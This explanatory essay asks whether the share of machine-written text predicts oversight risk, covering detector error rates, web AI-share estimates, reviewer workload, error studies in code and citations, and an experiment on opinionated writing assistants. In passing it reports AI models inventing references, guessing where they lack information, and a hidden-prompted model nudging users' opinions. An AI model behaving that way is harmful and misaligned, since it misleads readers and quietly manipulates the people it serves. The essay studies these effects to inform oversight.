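Suppose the newspaper's archive has 10,000 articles and the estimate of about 1.3% is correct. Then about 128 of the articles are by AI, and the detector flags 103 of them. It also flags 197 of the 9,872 human articles. An editor who confronted the writers of all 300 flagged articles would be wrong in 197 cases, or about two-thirds of the time, and would miss 25 AI articles.

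Word frequencies have the same limitation. In the one-word example, a sentence that contains the word has a 55% chance of being AI-written, and a sentence without it has a 9% chance. Those odds are too weak to classify any single sentence, yet the 10% estimate for the collection is exactly right. Another million sentences would make the collection estimate more precise but would not make it easier to tell whether AI wrote a particular sentence.

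A flag from a better detector, one that wrongly flags two web pages in 20,100, is strong evidence, at least about web pages. But that error rate might not hold for other writing, such as literary fiction. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when the researchers wrote. To judge how likely the flag is to be right, the organisers would need to know how often the detector flags short stories that people wrote, and roughly how many entrants use AI.

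### Why estimates for the web differ

Recent estimates of the AI share of the web range from 10% to about 50%, mostly because the studies counted different things.

| Study | What it covers | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages in a July 2026 web archive | EditLens score of at least 0.2 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Pages in the same archive with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | EditLens score of at least 0.2 | 35% |
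| Dolezal and colleagues | English-language websites new to the Internet Archive by mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted text in the longest paragraph | About 35% |
| Graphite, reported by Axios | New English-language articles and listicles, early 2025 to March 2026 | Most of the text AI-written or AI-assisted | About 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | Any AI generation or editing, corrected for detector error | 24% (33% for English-only pages) |

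Pew's 10% and 35% figures both come from running the open version of Pangram, an EditLens model, on pages from Common Crawl. The 10% figure covers all pages in the archive, and the 35% figure covers only those published since ChatGPT's release. The first figure is lower because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Pew could date only the pages that carry a publication date in their code, which make up 10% to 15% of the total, and it warns that these are not a random sample of the web.

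Dolezal and colleagues sampled new websites by drawing web addresses from the Internet Archive's index for each of 33 months up to May 2025. They balanced the sample so that heavily archived sites did not dominate. For each address, they took the oldest saved copy, extracted the main text and kept only the longest paragraph. They discarded pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English. They chose Pangram's commercial detector after testing how well four detectors handled problems such as short texts and leftover web code.

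The match between Dolezal and colleagues' 35% and Pew's figure is partly a coincidence. Their figure is for sites that were new in the first half of 2025, while Pew's covers pages from more than three and a half years, including the months just after ChatGPT's release, when few people were publishing AI text. The two studies also scored different amounts of text, a single paragraph in one and a whole page in the other.

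Graphite, the marketing agency, has the highest figure even though its rule is stricter than Pew's. Graphite counts an article only if most of its text is AI-written or AI-assisted, so a page with one AI paragraph could count under Pew's rule but not Graphite's. The difference must therefore come mainly from the choice of pages or from the detectors. Graphite left out shop pages, forums and everything else except articles and listicles, which are probably among the easiest things to publish in bulk with AI.

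The hardest gap to explain is between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 33% for English-only pages. The two studies used the same archive and the same open detector, a month apart. Visokay and colleagues criticise Pew for reporting flagged pages without correcting for the detector's errors, but the correction explains only a small part of the gap. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and the lowest share of AI pages it caught in Visokay and colleagues' English tests was 66%. Correcting for those error rates raises Pew's 10% to about 14%. The corrected figure would reach 33% only if the detector caught just 28% of AI pages.

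The rest of the difference probably comes from how the two studies prepared pages and set the detector. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed many login and navigation pages. Their detector setting was probably more sensitive, since it flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages, compared with about 1% for Pew's. Neither study shows how much each of these choices matters.

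Pew did test whether its result depended on the detector, by running 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial version as well. The two agreed on 96% of pages, which sounds better than it is. Both detectors flag few pages, so they would agree on most of them even if they flagged pages at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

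A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Pew's kappa was 0.61, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 90% of pages. The detectors' actual agreement was about six percentage points higher, out of a possible ten. If the two detectors flagged the same number of pages, both flagged slightly under half of the pages that at least one flagged.

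That is good enough for following a trend, and both versions showed the same rise over time, but it is weaker support for the level. Pew chose the threshold of 0.2 to bring the open detector's results close to the commercial one's, so the two totals were bound to be similar. The detectors also come from the same company and may make the same errors. Visokay and colleagues found that a later commercial version tended to miss the same AI texts as the open one, so they didn't count it as independent evidence.

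All five figures also count every page equally, regardless of how many people read it. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by the number and importance of other sites linking to them, which is a rough guide to prominence. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest-ranked group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% of pages in the highest-ranked group.

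## The argument from share to risk

Even if a company could measure its machine-written share exactly, the figure would matter for oversight only if it were connected to risk. The usual argument for a connection runs as follows:

1. AI-written passages contain more faults than human-written ones, or faults of a different kind.
2. Reviewers catch those faults no more often than they catch human ones.
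3. A fault costs about the same wherever it falls.
4. So the more of a text AI wrote, the more risk it carries.

This argument covers only undetected error, not influence or accountability gaps.

### The premises

One reason to expect more faults in machine-written text is that a model can state a wrong dose as fluently as a right one. Research on software also offers some support. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared probably AI-written code that real projects had accepted with matched human code. The two were similar in structure, and the changes that involved AI were smaller and more localized, but they needed more follow-up modification over time. Some of that modification probably repaired faults that review had missed.

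The faults may also differ in kind. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automatic checkers over human and AI code. In Python, more than 56% of the defects in human code were interface defects, which concern how parts of a program connect. Two of the AI models had more trouble with class design and the reuse of global names, which rarely cause defects in human code. A reviewer used to colleagues' mistakes might therefore check AI code for the wrong defects.

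But the same study found more defects in the human Python than in code from two of the models, and fewer than in code from a third. Whether AI text has more faults therefore depends on the model, and the answer can change within months. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by 2026, and the company expects it to be better within a year. These are opinions from a company that sells the model, but if they are right, a high share at Anthropic could soon indicate fewer faults.

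The best argument for the premise about reviewers is that AI text arrives without an author who can explain it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that, according to developers, AI-generated changes often lack a clear justification, which leaves the reviewer to work out what they are for. In the survey Kerner describes, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

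*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared, within the same open-source projects, how people review AI-written and human-written pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can examine before they are added. Among the pull requests that received any review, 25% of the human-written ones had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of the AI-written ones.

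That gap arises largely from AI reviewers joining in, so it is less alarming than it looks. When unreviewed requests are included, people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written requests and 31% of the human-written ones. However, about a quarter of their comments on AI-written requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written requests.

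Another reasonable objection is that people read AI text more suspiciously. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that labels the pull requests it attributes to AI. Labelled requests were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. None of these studies counted how many faults reviewers caught, so the premise is plausible but unproven.

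The weakest premise is that one error does about as much damage as another. It works best for a large, uniform collection, such as a shop's product descriptions. It could also hold on average in a mixed collection if people used AI equally for trivial and important passages.

But people choose where to use AI. Some of what it writes is the low-value code that *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* describes. Anthropic's staff also use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup that nobody would otherwise have done. A fault in an exploratory tool might waste an afternoon. If AI text is concentrated in work like that, the share overstates the risk. If people instead use AI for the hard part they can't do themselves, as the nurse did with the dose, the share understates the risk.

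### The formula

For each passage, three numbers matter: the chance that it contains a fault, the chance that review misses the fault, and the cost if the fault gets through. Multiplying them gives the passage's expected harm, and adding up the passages gives the harm to expect from the whole text:

expected uncaught harm = sum over passages of (chance of a fault) × (chance that review misses it) × (cost)

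Now let *a* be the average expected harm of an AI passage and *h* that of a human passage. A text with N passages and a machine-written share of s has an expected harm of

H = N × [(1 − s) × h + s × a] = N × [h + s × (a − h)]

If N, a and h stay the same while s changes, H rises with the share whenever a is greater than h. If all AI passages are alike and all human passages are alike, that condition becomes

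(AI fault chance × AI miss chance × AI cost) > (human fault chance × human miss chance × human cost)

The premises guarantee that risk rises with the share of machine-written text if AI passages have more faults than human ones, because both kinds of fault do equal harm and reviewers miss AI faults at least as often. AI faults that are different but no more frequent raise the risk only if they are harder to catch or do more harm.

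The premises aren't strictly necessary, though. An AI system that made half as many faults as a person would still be riskier if reviewers missed its faults three times as often.

The more demanding condition is that N, a and h stay the same. Comparing two documents by their share requires an AI passage in one to be about as dangerous as an AI passage in the other. The share's effect is also fairly small. If AI passages are twice as harmful as human ones, raising the share from 10% to 90% raises the expected harm by 73%, whereas the harm from a fault can easily differ a hundredfold between one passage and the next.

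### Two documents

Here are two invented documents of 100 passages each. Document A resembles the printer manual and is 90% machine-written. Document B resembles the patient leaflet and is 2% machine-written.

| Passages | Chance of a fault | Chance that review misses it | Cost | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90 AI and 10 human | 1% | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| B: 2 AI | 5% | 80% | 100 | 8.00 |
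| B: 98 human | 1% | 10% | 1 | 0.098 |

Document B's total is about 8.1, so the document with the 2% share carries about 80 times the risk of the one with the 90% share.

Most, but not all, of the difference comes from how harmful the faults are. If every fault in both documents did 1 unit of harm, B's expected harm would be about 0.18, still nearly twice A's.

The argument from share to risk works within document B. If a person had written its two AI passages, and they were as reliable and as well checked as the other 98, the expected harm would be about 0.3 instead of 8.1. The argument fails when an editor with time to check only one of the two documents picks A because 90% of it is machine-written.

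### The best reply

A defender of the share can accept all this and make a narrower claim about changes within one team. Suppose a team's share climbs from 30% to 70% while its kind of work, model and reviewers stay the same. People usually think about a passage when they write it. When AI writes it, review may be the only time anyone thinks about it, so a rising share can be a sign that people are giving the text less attention overall. In the formula, the chance that review misses a fault would rise along with the share. H could then rise even if AI and human passages were equally risky.

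At the company that He and colleagues studied, a manager who watched only the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored would have been right to worry about review. That share rose from almost nothing to about 90% between early 2024 and April 2026. Over the same period, the proportion of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the proportion that received a human-written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

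*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes a similarly modest case for using the share to measure automation. It argues that the AI-written share of merged lines has "some predictive signal" and is easier to measure than how much faster people are working.

However, review doesn't have to get worse as the share rises. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets, and lists ways in which automation could narrow the gap as well as widen it. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on oversight, and AI systems leave detailed logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. A team that spent the saved hours on careful reading would have better review even as its share of machine-written text rose.

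### Share and volume

The company in He and colleagues' study also produced far more code. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had roughly twice as many to review. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. This workload would have strained reviewers even if people had written all the code.

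The share of machine-written text is a poor guide to the time pressure on reviewers. Suppose a team writes 100 lines of code a day by hand, AI adds 400, and a reviewer has 100 minutes to read them all. The share is 80%, and the reviewer has 12 seconds per line. If AI's output rises to 900 lines, the share rises only to 90%, but the total doubles to 1,000 lines and the time per line halves to 6 seconds.

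As long as the human output stays constant,

total lines = human lines ÷ (1 − share)

so every halving of the human fraction doubles the amount to read. Going from 90% to 95% would cut the reviewer's time to 3 seconds a line.

But human output might not stay constant. If AI replaced half of the hand-written lines instead of adding new ones, the team would have 50 human lines and 450 AI lines. The AI share would also be 90%, but the reviewer would still have 12 seconds a line. If people and AI both doubled their output, the reviewer's time per line would halve while the share stayed at 80%.

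In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything experts can't understand. They examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for those without.

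If AI authorship itself were the problem, comments on human-written code should have fallen much less than they did. It seems more likely that comments fell in both groups because reviewers had too much to read. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the "human" requests must contain AI code that left no trace, and fewer comments could also mean cleaner code. Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed AI requests less often, typically by about 8 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor.

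Developers describe the same pressure. In the survey for *Level Up!*, respondents who agreed that it had been difficult to keep up with code reviews outnumbered those who disagreed by 3.4 to 1. One developer said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". In Kerner's survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

### Confounding by task

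People use AI more for some tasks than for others, so the share partly reflects the kind of work they do. This can even reverse the apparent relationship between AI use and error.

Suppose a publisher produces 1,000 routine passages, of which AI writes 900, and 1,000 specialist passages, of which AI writes 100. In routine passages, AI gets 2% wrong and people get 1% wrong. In specialist passages, AI gets 16% wrong and people get 8% wrong. AI is twice as error-prone at both tasks, yet it makes 34 errors in its 1,000 passages while people make 73 in theirs, because people write most of the specialist passages, where errors are more common. An analyst who ignored the type of passage would conclude that more AI meant fewer errors.

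He and colleagues warn that something similar may affect their own data, because the company may have tended to attach its AI label to safer changes. Developers who adopted AI early also differed from their colleagues, submitting far more pull requests even before they started using it.

A rising share within one team can be hard to interpret for similar reasons. *How to Be Wrong*, a lesson on measuring AI coding tools, considers a tool whose users start accepting 40% of its suggestions instead of 25%. The suggestions may have improved, but the users may also be under more time pressure, working on simpler tasks or becoming less critical. Google's completion formula counts accepted suggestions as AI code, so any of these changes could raise the share. More time pressure or less critical users would also raise the risk, but better suggestions would probably lower it.

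### Shares near 100%

The share of machine-written text becomes less informative about risk as it approaches 100%. If AI passages are twice as harmful as human ones, raising the share from 95% to 100% increases expected harm by less than 3%.

In principle, the last few percentage points could still show how much the volume has grown, since a team with 100 human-written lines a day has 2,500 lines in total at 96% and 5,000 at 98%. But the measurement would have to be very exact, because an error of two points, which is small for most ways of estimating the share, would make a team look the same as one with twice as much to review.

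### Gaming

Once a threshold is in place, people can change the share without changing the chance of a fault in a given passage, the chance of missing it or the harm it would do. If document A had to stay below 50%, its author could paste in 81 passages of old human-written boilerplate and reduce the share from 90% to just under 50%. If the boilerplate were as reliable as the rest, the expected harm would rise from 0.10 to 0.18, because there would be more text that could contain faults.

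Chinese students have found other ways to get under their universities' limits on AI text in theses. Sixth Tone describes a student, Wen Suyu, who wrote most of her dissertation herself. Eight hours of editing lowered its AI score from 17% to 14%. She then paid a service 360 yuan (about $50) to bring it down to 7%. She said the result "did not resemble human language at all". Another student told Hu and Zhang that a detector had flagged descriptions of experiments the student had done independently, and that revising and retesting the thesis cost 780 yuan.

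According to China Daily, services that help theses evade AI detection either edit the text by hand or have AI rewrite it. AI rewriting raises the actual machine-written share while lowering the measured share. A limit based on disclosure doesn't need a detector, but it relies on honesty. Two journalism schools, for example, tell students to mark AI text in red and keep it to 20% of the whole, but a student who is over the limit can mark less of it.

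People also inflate AI figures when their employer wants more AI use. Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use because of "tokenmaxxing", or running up usage for its own sake, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that the company has since warned its engineers that treating such figures as performance targets can drive up costs. If the AI share of code were a target, it would be at least as easy to inflate, for instance with long automated tests that nobody needs.

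Targets don't always lead to gaming. The company that He and colleagues studied had publicly aimed to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Developers could have done this by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the researchers checked for this and found that requests had become larger, and that the increase didn't come mainly from routine maintenance. But the target covered only output, so the company could meet it while human review declined.

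## Does the share predict errors?

If a larger share of machine-written text means more oversight risk, a collection of texts should contain more false statements as AI writes more of it. Dolezal and colleagues tested this on web text and found no sign of it. Studies of software and scientific papers have found some signs of it, but most of them measured only whether AI was involved, not how much of the text it wrote.

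### False claims on the web

Dolezal and colleagues used a detector to estimate the AI share in each of their 33 monthly samples of web pages. To measure accuracy, they had a language model extract up to five checkable claims, such as dates and statistics, from up to 6,000 characters of a page. Fifty people recruited online then looked for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or facing conflicting evidence. A month's error rate was the proportion of its claims that they marked as refuted.

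The correlation between the AI share and the error rate was −0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. If anything, months with a higher AI share had slightly lower error rates. But if the two were unrelated, chance would still produce a correlation at least this far from 0 about 27% of the time (p = 0.27).

By contrast, 75% of the 303 US adults in one survey leaned towards agreeing that they meet false information more often as AI content spreads. The paper's percentages for agreement, neutrality and disagreement add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong. If only the agreement figure is wrong, the correct figure is still about 65%.

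The test was too small to show that these people are mistaken. Fifty recruits with five articles each and up to five claims per article could give at most 1,250 verdicts, or about 38 a month, and some of those were second opinions on the same claim. If 5% of the claims on human pages and 10% of those on AI pages were false, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to 6.75% as the AI share rose from zero to 35%. But with only 38 claims, a month's measured rate would typically be off by nearly four points by chance. The expected correlation would be about 0.13, and with 33 months of data, a correlation below about 0.34 is not statistically significant. The study would miss a twofold difference in error rates between AI and human pages roughly nine times out of ten.

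By the same arithmetic, about 30% of the claims on AI pages would have to be false for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy from human pages. So the result is decent evidence that AI pages are not full of falsehoods, but almost no evidence about whether they are somewhat less accurate than human ones.

The scoring may also have favoured AI text. One would expect a language model that lacks a fact to invent something like a customer's story or a small local event. A fact-checker will probably find no evidence for or against such a claim and choose "not enough evidence", which doesn't count as an error.

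In months with more AI text, however, pages were more similar to one another in meaning (a correlation of 0.47 with the AI share) and more positive in tone (0.56). In direct comparisons, AI pages were 33% more similar to each other than human pages were, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high (0.70 against 0.34).

The three results differ partly because the researchers could measure similarity and tone more precisely than accuracy. Software scored similarity and tone, so they could use far more pages than fifty people could fact-check. They aimed to collect 10,000 web addresses a month. All three correlations were also calculated across successive months, so anything else that changed steadily on the web between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with the AI share too. For both reasons, the results don't establish that AI makes the web blander but no less accurate.

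### Faults in code

Software is a better place to look for errors, because projects keep a record of every change and a later bug fix suggests that something was wrong. Good comparisons with human code are still fairly scarce. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* points out that security benchmarks typically examine AI code without matched human code for comparison.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They traced each new line of code until someone changed or removed it, and sorted the changes by purpose. Within the same project, after adjusting for file type, bug fixes changed lines credited to AI agents at 1.51 times the rate for other lines (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.16). After six months, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of AI lines and 2.7% of human ones. AI code also triggered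 1.51 times as many serious security warnings per line.

Xia and Miller then measured the share itself, which is unusual in this literature. For each project and month, they calculated the percentage of existing code that agents had written and looked at the next month's commits (saved sets of changes). Each additional 10 percentage points of agent-written code was associated with 8% higher odds that a commit was a repair. In a project where 20% of commits are repairs, 8% higher odds would bring that figure to about 21%. Going from a 10% share to a 60% share would bring it to about 27%.

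This is the most direct evidence so far that a higher share of AI code goes with more errors. The relationship also held for commits by people alone, so it isn't explained by agents fixing their own code. But the model, as Xia and Miller describe it, adjusts only for the number of commits and each project's usual level of repairs, not for the date. AI's share was growing that year, so anything else that made repairs more common across all projects would look like an effect of the share.

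The share was much less useful for comparing projects. Across 177 projects, Xia and Miller measured how often AI lines were changed for any reason, relative to human lines, and tested six possible explanations for differences in this relative rate. AI's share of the changed lines was not a significant predictor, and a higher share went with a slightly lower rate. The proportion of pull requests merged without review was barely significant, and each extra 10 percentage points went with a rate about 6% higher. Together, the six explanations accounted for only 6% of the variation between projects.

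These findings are compatible. If AI lines need one and a half times as many fixes in every project, a project with more AI lines will need more fixes, even though its share of AI lines doesn't predict how good each one is.

Other studies found that AI code was no worse than human code, or even better. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the proportion of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly while AI's share of pull requests rose to about 90%. In the two weeks after merging an AI-labelled pull request, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such short-term signals don't capture slower kinds of damage.

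*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that introduced them. At every stage of a project's development, agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain such a change.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared AI's share of all commits in a project with its share of the commits that came immediately before a person's bug fix in the same file. If AI commits were as likely as any others to precede a fix, the two shares would be equal. The second share was only 0.33 times the first for Claude Code, 0.38 times for OpenHands and 0.56 times for Aider. On these figures, an overseer who assigned blame for bugs in proportion to AI's share of all commits would blame AI about two to three times too much.

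That result probably makes the agents look better than they are, because the study counted only fixes by people. Xia and Miller found that agents made close to half of the bug fixes to AI-written lines. The previous commit to a file is also a crude guide to who caused a fault in it.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* matched AI and human code the most carefully. It paired AI-written functions and files with human code of similar length, in the same language and from the same project, written before that project's first known use of AI. An automatic checker raised 10.0 warnings per thousand lines of AI code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code. Around half of the warnings in each group were about unused or ineffective code, which is untidy but often harmless. The rates of high-risk warnings were nearly equal, at 0.51 per thousand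 lines for AI code and 0.52 for human code. The study classed code only as AI or human, so it can't show whether a file with twice as much AI code has more faults.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things as errors. A checker's warning may never matter to anyone, and bug fixes reflect only the errors somebody found, so neglected code can look clean. Ratios can also mislead. In the projects that *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) examined, bug fixes rose from 9.6% to 16.9% of commits after developers adopted AI, mainly because the total number of commits fell. On balance, code from AI agents probably needs somewhat more repair than human code, but the difference is small enough that the choice of measure can hide or reverse it.

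### Invented references

References in scientific papers suit this question unusually well because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some genuine references always fail to match because of garbled titles or obscure sources, so they used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

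By August 2025, the estimated rate of invented references was 0.21% in biology preprints, 0.27% in biomedical journal articles, 0.39% in preprints from physics, mathematics and computer science, and 1.91% in preprints from the social sciences, law and the humanities. The researchers projected nearly 147,000 invented references for 2025 in these collections alone.

They also used word frequencies to estimate the share of AI text in abstracts from one of the collections. Subfields with more AI text had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44, and so did individual papers. This is the strongest evidence that the share predicts errors in written text, because the sample is huge and the study measured the amount of AI text rather than just its presence. But a correlation of 0.44 means that differences in AI text account for only about a fifth of the variation in invented references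 between subfields.

AI text in an abstract is a sign that the authors use AI, perhaps for finding sources as well as for wording, but it can't itself put an invented book into the bibliography. A chemist who has a chatbot polish every sentence but looks up each source by hand will have a high share of machine-written text and no invented references.

Scientists quickly took up AI for writing in early 2023, but invented references didn't begin their steepest rise until mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI tools that search the literature and generate citations. If so, the errors followed a change in what people used AI for more than a change in how much text it produced. A *Lancet* study summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) found an invented reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025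 and one in 277 in early 2026.

Experience also seems to matter. In papers with invented references, the senior authors had between 27% and 73% fewer earlier publications than those of comparable papers, depending on the collection. People writing alone or in small teams had the highest rates of invented references. Someone who knows a field well is more likely to notice that a cited book doesn't exist. Part of the link between AI text and invented references may therefore reflect who relies on AI most.

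Smaller studies that checked references more closely found invented ones even in papers by specialists. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences over two years, in a field that studies language models. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. One gave the correct title and venue of a real paper but credited it to prominent researchers who hadn't written it. Zhao and colleagues searched by title, so they would have counted that reference as genuine, and their totals are probably too low. Neither smaller study measured how much of each paper AI had written.

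At least one institution has already acted on the share without such evidence. In October 2025 a large preprint archive stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, citing the amount of AI text in them. Elazar and Antoniak confirmed that the share was higher in review papers, but estimated that there were almost six times as many AI-generated papers of other kinds, because scientists write many more of those. Their figures don't show which kinds of paper contain more mistakes.

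### Good prose as a sign of good work

AI can also make errors harder to spot by removing a clue readers used to rely on. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and treated publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough sign of merit.

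Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they did. The researchers found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores in place of publication.

An editor who used to take sophisticated prose as weak evidence of careful work would now be misled by it in AI-assisted papers. It doesn't follow that AI use makes papers worse. Kusumegi and colleagues say their study can't establish cause, and authors who use AI differ from those who don't. The study also classified papers only as AI-assisted or not, so we can learn little from the reversal about the effect of different amounts of AI text. Very complex prose might itself be a sign of heavier AI use, so the result could partly reflect the share of AI text, but the study wasn't designed to test that.

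Publication is a loose stand-in for accuracy, too. A dull paper can be free of mistakes and an exciting one can be wrong.

### When AI writes everything

The share of machine-written text does not determine the error rate, because texts written entirely by AI differ widely in reliability. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers asked language models for references. The proportion invented ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%, depending on the model and the date.

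The number of errors depends on the task as much as on the model. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) had three models write code from descriptions of functions in real projects. Compared with the human originals, the models produced on average about 4,000 fewer defective samples in Python and about 22,000 more in Java, although the machine-written share of their code was 100% in both languages.

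Models also differ in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, in which a model may decline to answer without losing points. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October was 4%.

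The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate, which makes it easy to mistake for the proportion of all answers that are wrong. It is closer to

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so the proportion of all questions that a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the proportion it fails to answer correctly. A model with a third of another's hallucination rate can therefore make twice as many errors. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest is wrong on 6% of all questions, while a model that knows 40% and guesses wrong on 20% of the rest is wrong on 12%.

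In practice, too, a model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and a net score of 43. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model was wrong on about 24% of the questions and declined about 9%, which makes its hallucination rate about 73%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the same ranking, at 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few.

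An overseer who knows that a report is 100% machine-written still can't tell whether the model guessed where it lacked information. If it did, the report may contain confident mistakes in places where a model that marked missing information would have left gaps the reader could see and fill.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who cite the share as a warning about errors usually run three claims together.

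The evidence that AI text has more errors than human text varies by the kind of text. AI text surely contains more invented references, since their number rose so sharply above its earlier level. Code from AI agents probably has modestly more errors than human code. Nobody yet knows whether AI text on the web has more errors.

The second claim is that more AI text means more errors. Testing it requires a measure of how much AI text there is, and only a few of the studies here have one. Xia and Miller's study of projects and Zhao and colleagues' study of papers both support the claim, but so weakly that the share would be a poor way to pick out the project or paper with the most mistakes. Dolezal and colleagues' test was too small to be strong evidence either way.

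The third claim, that more errors escape review, matters most for oversight but has the least evidence. Many errors do escape. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get past the moderators of a preprint archive, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, where 85.3% of the invented references remained. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 accepted bug fixes by AI agents and concluded that acceptance was not a reliable sign of good code.

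But a high escape rate for AI errors doesn't show that reviewers miss them more often than human errors, or that reviewers miss more errors as the share of AI text rises. To find out, researchers would have to plant known faults in texts with different shares of AI writing and count how many the reviewers catch, which none of these studies did.

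## Does the share predict influence on the writer?

The columnist whose tool kept suggesting phrases supporting rent control wrote a more favourable column than she would have alone. Separately, she may have come to see rent control more favourably herself. An editor could undo the effect on the column by cutting the suggested phrases, but any effect on her opinion would remain when she wrote her next column without the tool.

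The share presumably predicts influence on the text, since a column written mostly by a model will mostly express whatever view the model produced. Its link to the writer's beliefs is less obvious. In one set of experiments, people's opinions shifted even when they had accepted none of the AI's words.

### Suggestions that take a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported the first large experiment on this question in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the US to reply to a mock online post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. They could accept it word by word or keep typing. Hidden prompts instructed the model to explain why social media is good (for 508 people) or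 bad (for 491).

Most people used the assistant sparingly. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, wrote about 25% jointly with the model, and accepted 11.5% whole. About one in four people accepted nothing, while one in ten had the model write more than 75% of the post. If the model supplied half the words in the joint sentences, the average machine-written share would be about 24%.

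A separate group of 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence. A sentence scored 1 if it argued that social media is good, −1 if it argued that social media is bad, and 0 otherwise. The average post in each assisted group scored about 0.29 closer to the assistant's side than the average control post.

Whether 0.29 is a lot depends on how much people's posts differ anyway. Researchers often use Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average:

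d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation was 0.58, so d was 0.29 ÷ 0.58, or 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random post from the group with the favourable assistant would be more favourable than a random control post about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

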